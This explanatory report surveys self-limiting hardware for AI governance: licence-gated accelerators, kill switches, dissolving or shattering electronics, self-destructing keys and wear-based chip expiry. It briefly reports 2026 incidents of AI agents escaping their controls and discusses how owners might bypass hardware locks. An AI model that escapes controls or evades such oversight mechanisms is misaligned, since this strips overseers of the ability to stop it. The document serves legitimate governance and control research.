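# AI chips that expire: self-limiting hardware as a tool of AI governance

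## What is self-limiting hardware, and why has it been proposed for AI?

Self-limiting hardware is designed to degrade, expire or disable itself on a schedule, in response to a trigger, or when nobody has renewed its permission to run. Some AI governance researchers want to build this behaviour into AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large AI models. Such a chip would stop, or slow to a small fraction of its normal speed, unless its manufacturer, a regulator or a group of governments kept authorising it.

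### Why control ends at the sale

Training and running an AI model consist mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip specialized for this work, and it carries out thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors (GPUs). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware, reports that Nvidia's H100, a well-known accelerator, has 80 billion transistors and that the largest training runs join hundreds or thousands of such chips.

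Few firms can make these chips. A leading factory costs many billions of dollars and depends on process knowledge that takes decades to build up. Ansari notes that, as of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the making of advanced logic chips, and that the world had fewer than two dozen plants for the more advanced generations. The most advanced plants need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. This concentration makes self-limiting hardware conceivable, because if a handful of governments agreed on a mechanism, it could be built into every cutting-edge accelerator, whoever bought it.

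For now, governments use the same narrowness more crudely, through export controls. Since October 2022 the US Department of Commerce has required exporters to get its permission before sending accelerators above certain performance levels to China and some other countries. The rule also covers chips made abroad with American components, tools or software. Officials often adjust the terms. They have eased the review of some chips for China on condition that a US laboratory tests them first, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. In November 2026 they tightened the rules by requiring permission for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Customs officers cannot detect the problem this rule concerns, because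 the chip stays lawfully in one country while a customer in another rents it over the internet.

All of these rules apply to the transaction, but the chip keeps working for years afterward. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the problems this causes. Exporters check a buyer's name against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. After the sale, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to learn who holds a chip or what it is computing. Officials therefore restrict whole countries and product classes, which burdens harmless buyers and gives foreign firms a reason to stop using American parts in their products. A chip that needed continuing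 permission to operate would let the seller's government act after the sale, on one chip or one owner at a time.

In the hardware proposals, a "licence" is a digitally signed message that lets a particular chip run for a set time or a set amount of computation. Export lawyers use the same word for the government's permission to ship goods, which is better called an export permit to avoid confusion.

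### Three families

Engineers can design a device to stop working in three broad ways. The first is to build it from materials that dissolve, shatter or otherwise disappear after a set time or on a trigger. Such devices are called transient electronics, and researchers developed them mainly for medical implants and military sensors. The second is to use ordinary materials but include circuits that damage themselves or wear out. The third is to leave the chip physically intact but make it stop working when its licence runs out.

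The families of self-limiting hardware differ in whether anyone can reverse the shutdown, what triggers it, whether the device needs contact with the outside world, and whether it stops working (fails closed) or carries on (fails open) when it cannot complete a check.

| Family | Reversible? | Trigger | Outside contact | Fails open or closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material that falls apart | No | Elapsed time, surroundings, or a command | None if timed; needed if a command starts it | Closed if timed; open if it waits for a command |
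| Circuits that damage themselves or wear out | Mostly no; some wear partly recovers | Age, use, detected tampering, or a command | None for wear or tampering; needed for a command | Closed, slowly, for wear; open if it waits for a command |
| Licences that run out | Yes, with a new licence | End of the permitted time or computation | Occasional, to deliver the next licence | Closed |

The last column depends more on the trigger than on the family. A chip that must receive an order to destroy itself keeps working if the order never arrives, while a chip that needs a fresh licence every month stops without any order. Only the second design is much use when an authority has lost track of a chip, as happens under export controls.

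Locking a chip is reversible, which has both an advantage and a drawback compared with destroying it. If an authority lets a licence lapse by mistake, it can issue another the same day, whereas a mistaken self-destruction ruins equipment that may cost tens of thousands of dollars per chip. But a locked chip still works underneath, so its owner has a strong incentive to bypass the lock, while the owner of a destroyed chip has nothing to recover.

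Researchers in AI governance have settled almost entirely on licences. None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey relies on decaying material or wear. The closest to physical self-destruction is a chip that permanently disables itself when it detects tampering, and its purpose is to protect a licensing system. People who design AI policy have hardly asked whether mechanisms based on decay or wear could do more for AI accelerators.

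### The parts that a licence depends on

Licensing works only if the chip can tell genuine licences from forged ones, which it does by checking a digital signature. The authority holds a private key, a very large secret number, and publishes a public key that is mathematically paired with it. The authority uses the private key to compute a signature from the licence's text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that text and that only the holder of the private key could have produced it. If a forger changes a single character, the check fails, and working out the private key from the public one would take impractically long. This method suits a chip whose owner may be hostile, because the chip can check a licence without holding any secret. It needs only the right public key, stored where the owner cannot replace it.

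An owner could try to reuse last month's licence, since its signature is still valid. The usual remedy is a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a new random number with each request, the authority includes that number in the licence it signs, and the chip accepts only a licence containing that number.

The chip must store the public key and any count of used-up permission so that neither can be rewritten. Chip designers do this with fuses and antifuses, tiny elements that a circuit can change only once. A fuse breaks a connection, and an antifuse makes one. A row of them can hold a key for the life of the chip, or a counter that moves in only one direction.

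The instructions that check the licence usually sit in firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Manufacturers can update firmware remotely, so some authors think licences could be added to existing accelerators without a new chip design. But an owner who could load altered firmware could leave out the check. The chip must therefore verify the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it. The small part of the chip that performs the first verification is called the root of trust. Nothing else verifies this part, and every other security check relies on it working correctly. The H100 already has a root of trust, which Ansari describes as based on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture.

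Together these parts make a dead man's switch, a control that acts when an expected signal fails to arrive. The name comes from machines such as trains, where the brakes come on if the driver lets go of a handle. The version most often proposed for accelerators is offline licensing, which does not require the chip to be constantly connected. Each licence covers a certain amount of time or work, and when it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until someone supplies another.

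### Three aims that need different locks

Advocates have proposed such chips for at least three purposes, and a lock that is good enough for one may be useless for another, depending largely on who has the chip and whether anyone can inspect it. Engineers distinguish tamper-evident hardware, which shows that it was opened, from tamper-responsive hardware, which reacts to being opened, for instance by erasing its keys. Tamper-proof hardware, which nobody can open successfully, is largely an ideal.

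Making smuggled or stolen chips worthless is the aim closest to current policy. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, calls export control enforcement an especially promising near-term use. But tampering is hardest to prevent here, because the holder can keep the chip in a private laboratory indefinitely, and evidence of tampering is no use if no inspector visits. CNAS concedes that manufacturers do not typically design today's commercial protections to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. Imperfect protection can still help because the aim is partly economic. Smuggling becomes unprofitable once unlocking a chip costs more than the chip is worth to the buyer. A few unlocked chips do little harm, though a cheap method of unlocking every chip could do much more. A related tool, location verification, estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds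 to known servers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara and colleagues, 2025) treats it separately from licensing because it can reveal a diverted chip without disabling it.

A government might instead want to make sure that companies at home train very large models only with its approval. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) presents offline licensing as a way to prevent unregulated training of potentially dangerous models. The lock can be weaker for this purpose, because the government knows who the firm is and where its data centre is, and a court can fine the firm. CNAS thinks tamper-evidence could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. Measurement is harder, because data from a single chip can't show whether its calculations belong to one enormous training run or to a thousand small jobs.

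The third aim is to enforce a treaty between states that do not trust each other. Experts disagree about how tamper-resistant the hardware must be for this. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) is an early description of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a programmable compliance processor is attached to each accelerator. It requires that even highly sophisticated tampering be unable to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device. Ansari thinks this is the wrong standard and prefers tamper-evident assurance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating rather than trying to make it physically impossible. The disagreement is largely about timing. Evidence of tampering deters a state only if inspectors find it, and other governments respond, before the state has benefited from cheating, and a large training run can be over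 in a few months. Ansari's standard looks adequate if inspections are frequent, and engineers could meet it sooner, but the memo's standard is hard to avoid if they are not.

A treaty may not need chips that switch themselves off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. One scheme it describes would use narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, where they can run confidential computations. This equipment would show whether a party has complied, and governments would decide how to respond.

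### From the 2024 reports to the kill-switch debate

In October 2023, before the main proposals appeared, the US Commerce Department asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some export controls. In January 2024 CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre accelerator, which would block the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. It estimated that this would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* the same month. Under its version of offline licensing, a chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expired. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme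 in which customers pay to switch on features already present in a processor.

Later work split between minimal and more ambitious designs. *Near-Term Enforcement* took the minimal approach, arguing in April 2024 that a firmware update could bring offline licensing to existing chips within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. The flexible-guarantee memo of July 2024 called for much stronger hardware that could enforce rules not yet written. Two years later, Ansari still rated built-in off-switches as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

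In the summer and autumn of 2026 the idea reached a much larger public, and its purpose shifted. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their controls, politicians and company leaders began to call for an AI "kill switch". Most of them did not have chips in mind. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026), for instance, reported on a US bill of July 2026 that covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible switches at every level from a single chip to a data centre, a network or a software account. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* presented the CNAS proposal of 2024 as "the proposed ultimate kill switch", and cutting the power, the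 more obvious alternative, soon looked weaker than many had assumed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that US officials could not lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway system quickly, and that backup generators or batteries might keep it running even if they did.

An emergency stop requires a shorter licence than export enforcement does. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that every data-centre chip might require a message from the authorities each minute and stop without it. If a licence lasts for a time T and the chip holds only one at a time, an authority that decides to stop the chip must wait up to T, and on average half of T, for the current licence to expire. With a T of one minute, the stop is almost immediate, but a network fault of a minute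 or two would also halt every data centre that depends on the signal. With a T of 30 days, chips would keep running through such faults, but a runaway system could also keep running for up to a month. The offline licences of 2024 belong near the long end of that range because they are meant for smuggled chips and unapproved training runs, where a few weeks' delay may be tolerable.

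## Can the material of a chip be made to fall apart?

Researchers have made circuits that dissolve in water and silicon chips that shatter on command. These devices were small, simple or not running when they broke down, and none was a modern high-power processor.

Transient electronics developed mainly for medical uses. After a head injury, doctors may want to monitor the pressure inside a patient's skull for a few weeks, and a sensor that then dissolves spares the patient a second operation to remove it. Armies were interested because soldiers leave behind radios and sensors that an enemy can pick up. Neither use requires a chip that runs hot for years before it fails, which is much of the reason this research is far from applicable to AI accelerators.

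### Lifetimes set by thickness and chemistry

*Stretchable and Biodegradable Thermally Expandable Composites with Microfluidics* (Eom, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to end a device's life. In passive transience, the maker fixes the lifetime in advance by choosing the materials and their thickness. In triggered transience, the device stays intact until a trigger such as heat, light, moisture or mechanical stress sets off its destruction.

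Passive transience usually depends on water. Silicon and some metals dissolve in water very slowly. A layer of thickness h that dissolves at a steady rate r lasts for a time h/r, so in principle a designer can choose the lifetime by choosing the thickness. In practice r varies a great deal. *Transient electronics for sustainability* (Bae, Choi and Kang, 2025), a review of dissolvable devices, gives a rate of 1.2 to 12 micrometres a day for magnesium in a liquid that imitates body fluid, so a magnesium wire 0.3 micrometres thick would last between 36 minutes and six hours. Molybdenum in a neutral solution at room temperature loses about 0.001 micrometres a day, so a molybdenum wire of the same thickness would last about ten months. Temperature, acidity and dissolved salts all change the rate.

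Designers therefore cover the working parts with a protective layer, which accounts for most of the device's lifetime. Bae and colleagues describe a wax-based film that protected a magnesium wire of that thickness for up to three weeks in salt solution at body temperature. A much thinner layer of silicon oxide protected magnesium for 22 days at 70 °C, and a plastic film filled with mineral flakes kept a device working for more than 40 days.

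These periods are close to the length of a monthly licence, but such layers are unreliable timers. Water first enters through flaws and corrosion spreads from there, so the time of failure depends largely on the worst flaw. Performance also declines before the device fails, as the material thins. This shifts a sensor's readings, and it might make a processor give wrong answers for some time before it stops. Bae and colleagues list precise control of lifetime among the field's main unsolved problems.

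The circuits are also very simple. The most advanced factory-made examples in the review are single logic gates, which need only a few transistors each, whereas an H100 has 80 billion. Bae and colleagues leave microprocessor-grade circuits to future research, and note that a device's inorganic layers can usually be no more than a few micrometres thick if it is to dissolve. That leaves little room for stacking wires, as ordinary chips do, which limits how densely a designer can pack the circuit. Dissolvable metals also conduct up to two to four times less well than copper, silver or gold, a serious handicap in a chip whose wires carry heavy currents.

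### DARPA's vanishing electronics

The largest attempt to get beyond medical devices was the Vanishing Programmable Resources (VAPR) programme, announced in January 2013 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. According to DARPA's *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013), cheap electronics had become so common on the battlefield that tracking and recovering every device was almost impossible. The agency wanted electronics that were as capable and rugged as ordinary ones but would break down when triggered, without needing to be under water. Defense One's *DARPA aims to turn computer chips into dust* lists three kinds of trigger the programme considered: a radio command, a time limit, and a change in the surroundings.

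DARPA's planned final demonstration was more modest than these aims. It was a circuit like those in environmental or medical sensors that could communicate with a distant user. The programme's web page, DARPA's *Vanishing Programmable Resources*, also mentions lifetimes that could be "adjusted in real-time". This aim is the closest to a renewable licence, since a device whose remaining life someone could extend remotely would need continuing permission to keep working.

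The contracts were small by military standards, and four of them came to about $12.6 million in total. Honeywell received $2.5 million in December 2013 to develop transient parts that performed as well as commercial ones. The work was to end with a prototype circuit that could take instructions from a remote user, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Honeywell to investigate transient electronic components able to decompose on demand* (2013). BAE Systems received $4.5 million the following month. On 31 January 2014 DARPA awarded $2,128,834 to PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto owned by Xerox, according to a contract notice reprinted in SAM Daily's *Vanishing Programmable Resources (VAPR)* (2014). DARPA awarded IBM $3,455,473 on the same day, according to a separate notice in SAM Daily. SRI International, a research institute, worked on a vanishing battery, according to Military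 & Aerospace Electronics' *IBM and PARC to design sensitive electronics for military* (2014).

IBM and PARC both chose to mount chips on strained glass. Manufacturers can treat glass so that its outer layer is compressed and its core is stretched. These forces balance until something breaks through the outer layer. The stored stress then drives cracks through the whole sheet, as in a shattered car side window, and a chip bonded firmly to the glass breaks with it. IBM planned to reduce ordinary silicon chips to powder, and its design needed an outside radio signal to trigger the break. PARC proposed to start with "dummy" circuits, pieces of silicon standing in for working chips.

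PARC demonstrated its version several dozen times at a DARPA conference in September 2015. A visitor pointed an ordinary laser pointer at the device, which fell apart within a couple of seconds, according to PARC's *DARPA-Funded Vanishing Electronics Offers Commercial Promise in Personal Data Protection*. The laser served only as a signal to switch on a small heater in the device, which started the first crack in the glass. Greg Whiting, who led the work, said in FedScoop's *DARPA's VAPR program* that the signal could come from almost anything, including a radio receiver, a chemical sensor or a web application. The fragments were no bigger than 150 micrometres, roughly the width of two human hairs.

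This separation of signal from energy is the most useful part of the demonstration for AI governance, because ordinary electronics, rather than the glass, could determine when to destroy the chip, on any grounds, including an expired licence. Hackett (2015) reported in *Xerox Has Made Disintegrating Computer Chips* that PARC's chief executive had a narrower use in mind, destroying cryptographic keys.

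VAPR reached its main technical goals. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists the results for fiscal year 2016. Researchers had built small, fully working systems that ran reliably for more than 100 hours and then vanished within 30 seconds of the trigger, with a variation of 10 seconds or less. The listed results do not include lifetimes that a user could extend during operation.

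The programme then turned from electronics to aircraft. By the time VAPR was two years old, DARPA had started a related programme, ICARUS, to develop unpowered delivery vehicles that would disappear after dropping off supplies, according to the trade site I-Connect007. VAPR's plans for 2017 concentrated on materials for such a vehicle, which was to carry loads of about three pounds. The only electronic device planned as a final test was a sensor with a wireless link. VAPR received $9 million in each of fiscal years 2016 and 2017, and DARPA's 2018 budget contained no money for it.

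### Laboratory work since then

PARC's method requires a chip to sit on special glass. *Towards Transient Electronics through Heat Triggered Shattering of Off-the-Shelf Electronic Chips* (Pandey and Mastrangelo, 2022) describes a way to alter finished chips instead. The two University of Utah engineers bought chips on eBay, cut grooves into the backs, and packed the grooves with a material that swells enormously when heated. The swelling forces the grooves apart, and cracks run through to the front.

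The chips were 15 millimetres square, and the trigger was a heating pad at 160 to 190 °C. The first cracks appeared 0.35 to 12 seconds after the pad had warmed up to its set temperature. Each chip would have broken into about 400 pieces if every groove had cracked all the way through, but the actual number was 5 to 60 per cent of that, or roughly 20 to 240. The average piece was therefore between 1 and 3.5 millimetres across, much coarser than PARC's dust.

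An army wants the pieces to be small because an enemy might study a large fragment or recover data from it. An AI regulator could accept much larger pieces than DARPA wanted, since an accelerator broken into even 20 pieces can't train a model.

Accidental breakage is more worrying. In the standard theory of brittle fracture, which Pandey and Mastrangelo use, the stress needed to extend a crack varies inversely with the square root of its depth, so a groove four times as deep needs only half the stress. Deeper grooves made the material shatter faster and more completely, but for the same reason, rough handling or uneven heating could break the chip more easily. The Utah experiments show that a prepared chip will break on command, but they did not cover packaging, power management or the reliability of a working chip, so they do not show that it will stay intact until then.

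Eom and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, with a soft sheet that begins to swell at about 85 °C. In one test, tiny heaters made the sheet swell, which broke an array of silicon transistors on top of it. The transistors' channels were 20 micrometres long, about a thousand times longer than those in a modern processor. In another test, the swelling pushed a liquid through narrow passages to a set of small lights, where it dissolved their metal connections. The researchers put the lights out one at a time by switching on eight heaters in a chosen order.

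Such selective damage would be useful in an accelerator because a regulator could partly disable the chip instead of destroying it. But the lights had exposed connections that a liquid could reach. A processor's wiring lies in many layers above the transistors, under a protective coating, and the experiment provides no evidence that the same approach would work there. There is also little evidence about accidental triggering. A related device, built to release drugs, did not leak even when gently shaken, but the test lasted only a day.

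Other researchers have used triggers that remove a coating, exposing the material beneath to its surroundings, which then destroy it. In *Near-Infrared Triggered Degradation for Transient Electronics*, Istif, Ali and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser on coated metal parts a few millimetres across. The metal turned the light into heat, and the coating began to break down within a minute. More than half of the coating was gone after three minutes and all of it after 15. The metal survived until a corrosive solution reached it. The paper also describes earlier devices that responded to ultraviolet light, to temperatures of around 55 °C, or to moisture in the air, with humidity helping to determine how long the moisture-sensitive device lasted.

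Jamshidi, Chen and Montazami (2020), in *Active Transiency*, came closest to combining a long life with rapid breakdown. Their film showed no detectable change during six months in room air, yet lost most of its mass within 40 seconds in water. The electronics were a single track of silver ink. Its resistance began to rise sharply after 19 seconds, as the film beneath it broke up, although the silver did not dissolve.

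### What would change in an accelerator

Heat is the most obvious obstacle. A busy processor can run at 70 to 90 °C. The coating that Istif and colleagues tested breaks down completely at about 70 to 75 °C, and the sheet made by Eom and colleagues starts to swell at about 85 °C, so normal use could destroy a chip fitted with either. The Utah material's trigger temperature leaves a wider margin during use, but common electronic solders melt above 200 °C, which is hot enough to trigger the material while the chip is being packaged. Accelerators also lose most of their heat through the back of the chip, where a metal plate carries it to air or liquid. The grooves in the Utah chips covered more than half of the back, and their filling would probably conduct heat far less well than silicon.

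Dissolvable materials have almost the opposite problem, because an accelerator's package keeps water out. In most liquid-cooled systems, the coolant flows through a plate pressed against the package and never touches the silicon. A passive timer that relies on water would therefore not run unless the maker sealed water inside. Bae and colleagues describe no such timer. Even if one existed, its speed would depend on temperature, which the owner could change by adjusting the cooling.

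Larger chips are more likely to destroy themselves by accident. Pandey and Mastrangelo compare a grooved chip to a chain in which each groove site is a link that may fail. If each site has an independent chance p of cracking by accident in a year, a chip with n sites has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of breaking. The largest accelerator chips have nearly four times the area of the Utah chips, which would mean about 1,600 sites instead of 400. None of these studies measured how often a device destroys itself by mistake over years of use, so the value of p used here, one in 100,000, is invented. At that rate, the larger chip would have a 1.6 per cent chance of breaking each year. A data centre with 10,000 of them would lose about 160 a year, worth several million dollars at tens of thousands of dollars per chip, even if no one had broken a rule.

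The reported lifetimes also fall far short of an accelerator's working life. Five years of continuous use is about 43,800 hours, more than 400 times the 100 hours that DARPA reported. Jamshidi's film survived for six months, but in room air and without the heat of a processor.

Timing is a weakness only for passive devices. The better triggered devices fail within seconds of the signal, and DARPA's 10-second variation in this delay would be tolerable even for an emergency licence lasting one minute. But triggered devices do not measure when a licence has run out, so the chip would still need an electronic clock.

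Whether a renewed licence could save the chip depends on when it arrives, as the table shows.

| Work | What the researchers tested | Timing | Could renewed permission stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolvable devices reviewed by Bae and colleagues | Implants, sensors, single logic gates | Often weeks in liquid, hard to set precisely | No |
| Stressed glass from PARC | Small electronic device on glass | A couple of seconds after the signal | Only before the signal |
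| Small systems reported by DARPA | Complete small electronic systems | Within 30 seconds, varying by 10 or less | Only before the trigger |
| Heated chips, Pandey and Mastrangelo | Finished chips, not running | First cracks after 0.35 to 12 seconds at full heat | Only before the cracks start |
| Swelling sheet, Eom and colleagues | Transistor array and small lights | One light at a time, in a chosen order | Yes, for parts not yet triggered |
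| Light-sensitive coating, Istif and colleagues | Coated metal parts | Starts within a minute, complete by 15 | Only by stopping the light early |
| Water-sensitive film, Jamshidi and colleagues | One conductive track | Sharp change after 19 seconds in water | Only before it gets wet |

A passive layer is the worst fit for licensing because it keeps dissolving whether or not the owner has permission. A triggered material could work with renewable permission, but only if electronics on the chip checked each licence and withheld the trigger signal while the licence was valid. Those electronics would have to be as trustworthy as the ones in a licensing scheme that only locks the chip.

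Destroying a chip, unlike locking it, leaves the owner nothing to recover, but this advantage would disappear if the owner defeated the check first. The triggers made by PARC and by Eom and colleagues also need electrical power to start the damage, so a chip whose trigger had lost power would stay intact after its licence ran out.

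## Can an ordinary chip damage itself or wear out on schedule?

An ordinary chip can damage itself on command, and engineers have built a small circuit that destroys its own secret key this way. Making one wear out on a set date is much harder, because chips of the same design age at different rates, and heat and workload change those rates.

### How chips age

The wires in a chip are so narrow that the current in them slowly moves the metal. Flowing electrons push atoms along the wire, a process called electromigration. Atoms pile up in some places and leave gaps in others, and once a gap spans the wire, no current can pass. Engineers estimate the time to failure, t, with Black's law:

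t = (A / Jⁿ) × exp(E / kT)

Here J is the current density in the wire, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Engineers fit A, n and E to measurements. Because temperature is in the exponent, small changes in it have a large effect on the wire's expected life. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, a common value for copper wires, warming a wire from 70 to 80 °C cuts its expected life by more than half. If n is 2, doubling the current cuts the expected life to a quarter.

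Dielectric breakdown is a failure of the insulation inside a transistor. A very thin insulating layer separates the transistor's gate, the electrode that turns the current on and off, from the current itself. The voltage across this layer gradually creates defects, which eventually join into a conducting path and short-circuit the transistor. A higher voltage makes this happen much sooner.

Transistors also slow down with use, as electric charge becomes trapped in them. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this slowing depends on the work the chip does and partly reverses when the electrical stress stops. Designers allow for it by leaving some spare time in each clock cycle or raising the voltage slightly, and they usually plan for about ten years of ageing. The chip starts to make errors once the slowing exceeds this margin.

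### A key that destroys itself

*3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit that deliberately uses electromigration and dielectric breakdown. The circuit is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a chip's unique key from accidental variations in its manufacture. The group, from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell Technology, has tested PUF designs on chips from the 12-nanometre manufacturing generation down to 3 nanometres. The H100's 4-nanometre generation is within that range, so the manufacturing process is no obstacle to putting such a circuit in an accelerator.

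*Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) explains that the chip destroys the key by raising the voltage on the lines that feed the key-generating circuits. The extra current causes electromigration in the longest wires until they break, while the extra voltage breaks down the insulation in the transistors. Either kind of damage could spoil the key, and using both makes it less likely that a readable part survives.

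Marvell refers to self-destructing keys, which is more accurate than the self-destructing microchip described in some press coverage. Authentication fails because the damaged circuit can no longer produce the key that proves the chip's identity, but the processor itself stays intact.

The effect of destroying the key would depend on what the accelerator used it for. *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm* (Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues, 2024) lists key generation as one of the main components of a trusted platform module, a standard security component that serves as a root of trust. If the accelerator needed the key to decrypt its firmware or pass its start-up checks, destroying the key would stop it permanently, and no later licence could revive it. If it used the key only to identify itself to a remote service, it could go on training models offline. As with any locked chip, the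 processor itself would still work, and destroying the key would not make the start-up check harder to bypass.

Marvell has described a separate PUF design that lets a user invalidate one key and generate another on the same chip. The company wants to avoid replacing hardware whenever a key leaks, because replacement involves slow approval and purchasing. Invalidating the key in an accelerator with this kind of PUF need not disable the chip permanently, since the user could generate a new one.

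Deciding when to destroy the key may be harder than destroying it. At the same 2024 conference, Moore reports, a Columbia University team presented a sensor that detects a probe touching the wiring between a processor and its memory. The first version raised false alarms when hot and missed probes when cold, so the team made the circuit adjust for temperature. The sensor responds by turning on protections such as encryption, so a false alarm only reduces speed. If it instead destroyed a key that an accelerator needed to start, a false alarm would ruin the chip.

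The researchers told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days in 2024 that an owner might enter a destruct code before recycling a device, or that the chip might damage itself if someone tampered with its metal case. They also suggested devices with a limited lifespan, such as military equipment whose data should last only until a mission ends. They had applied for a patent but did not know when the technology would reach the market. In the uses they described in detail, a command or a sensor starts the damage, and the circuit does not measure time. Like PARC's shattering glass, the circuit also needs power to do this.

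A PUF can also lose its key by accident. In the circuit that Hunt-Schroeder and colleagues built, about 3.5 bits in every 100,000 come out wrong. At that rate, about one in 110 readings of a 256-bit key would contain an error, which error correction can normally repair. If ageing caused more errors than the correction could repair, a chip that depended on the key would stop working.

### How long accelerators last anyway

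If accelerators wore out within a few years, governments would hardly need to add an expiry mechanism, because smuggled chips would stop working on their own. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported a claim that a heavily used GPU typically lasts one to two years, and three at most. The site could not verify the identity of its source, an unnamed person described as an AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

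In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the quotation to what looks like a paid interview for investors and collected evidence against it. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server containing A100s, accelerators that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Nvidia's finance chief made a similar statement about GPUs shipped six years earlier, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). These companies all benefit if investors believe chips last long, so records from working clusters are better evidence.

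The longest of these records comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years, and *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses its GPU failures. TrendForce summarised failures over a much shorter period, while Meta trained Llama 3 on H100s. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues bought second-hand V100s, a model released in 2018, and ran them for a year. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studies errors on Delta, a University of Illinois cluster that includes A100s and H100s.

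| Cluster | GPUs and period | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan (*SSH-Net*) | 19,319 over nearly seven years | First lost connection or uncorrectable memory error | 4,220 GPUs, or 22 per cent |
| Meta's H100s (TrendForce) | 16,384 over 54 days | Interruptions caused by GPUs or their memory | 220, equivalent to about 9 per cent a year |
| Second-hand V100s (Cao and colleagues) | 128 over one year | GPUs that needed replacing | One, or 0.8 per cent |
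| Delta (Cui and colleagues) | 1,168 over 855 days | Serious errors, many of them cleared by a reset or reboot | Each machine available 99.5 per cent of the time |

Much of the difference between these numbers comes from what each study counted. A GPU that interrupts a job often still works. Of the 58 incidents that Cao and colleagues recorded, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight required new parts, and only one of those parts was a GPU. They had stress-tested the cards beforehand and thrown out the weak ones, so an average used card would probably do worse. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 GPUs at the Chinese company ByteDance, attributes 46 per cent of fault reports to software and 41 per cent to hardware.

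On the most pessimistic reading of these figures, in which every interruption in Meta's run meant a dead chip, about 75 per cent of the chips would still be working after three years and 57 per cent after six if the rate stayed the same. Data-centre companies may replace their accelerators sooner because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but a buyer who cannot legally get newer ones has less reason to retire old ones.

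How long Titan's GPUs lasted also depended on their surroundings. Cold air entered the cabinets from below, and more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the bottom section survived three years, by Goedecke's reading of the published curves. After six years, survival in that section ranged from over 90 per cent in the lowest positions to over 60 per cent in the highest. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, which analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, found that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. The manufacturing batch seems to have mattered too. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) separates old from new batches because researchers believe they failed in different ways.

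### Wear as a calendar

Accelerators last too long to expire naturally, so a designer would have to add a part that wears out much sooner and disables the rest of the chip. Suppose these parts last three years on average, with a standard deviation of six months. If their lifetimes follow a normal distribution, about 95 per cent fail within two standard deviations of the average, or between two and four years. The rest are split evenly between early and late failures, so in a fleet of 10,000, about 250 lawful chips fail at least a year early and about 250 keep running for a year or more after their permission ends.

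Real lifetimes are rarely so symmetrical. IEEE's *Device Wearout* notes that reliability engineers usually describe wear with Weibull or lognormal distributions. With a lognormal distribution that has the same average and standard deviation, fewer than 1 per cent of the chips would fail before the end of year two, which is better for honest owners, but about 3.4 per cent would outlast year four, which is worse for a regulator.

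Engineers can narrow the spread by using many parts instead of one. *Bounded-Lifetime Integrated Circuits* (Gupta and Kahng, 2008) proposed using electromigration to give chips expiry dates. The chip contains a series of short-lived wires, and each wire starts to wear out only after the one before it has failed. If each wire lasts an average time μ with a standard deviation σ, and the wires fail independently, then N wires last an average of Nμ in total, with a standard deviation of √N × σ, so the spread shrinks by a factor of √N relative to the total. For example, 36 wires that each last a month, give or take five days, would last three years in total, give or take one month.

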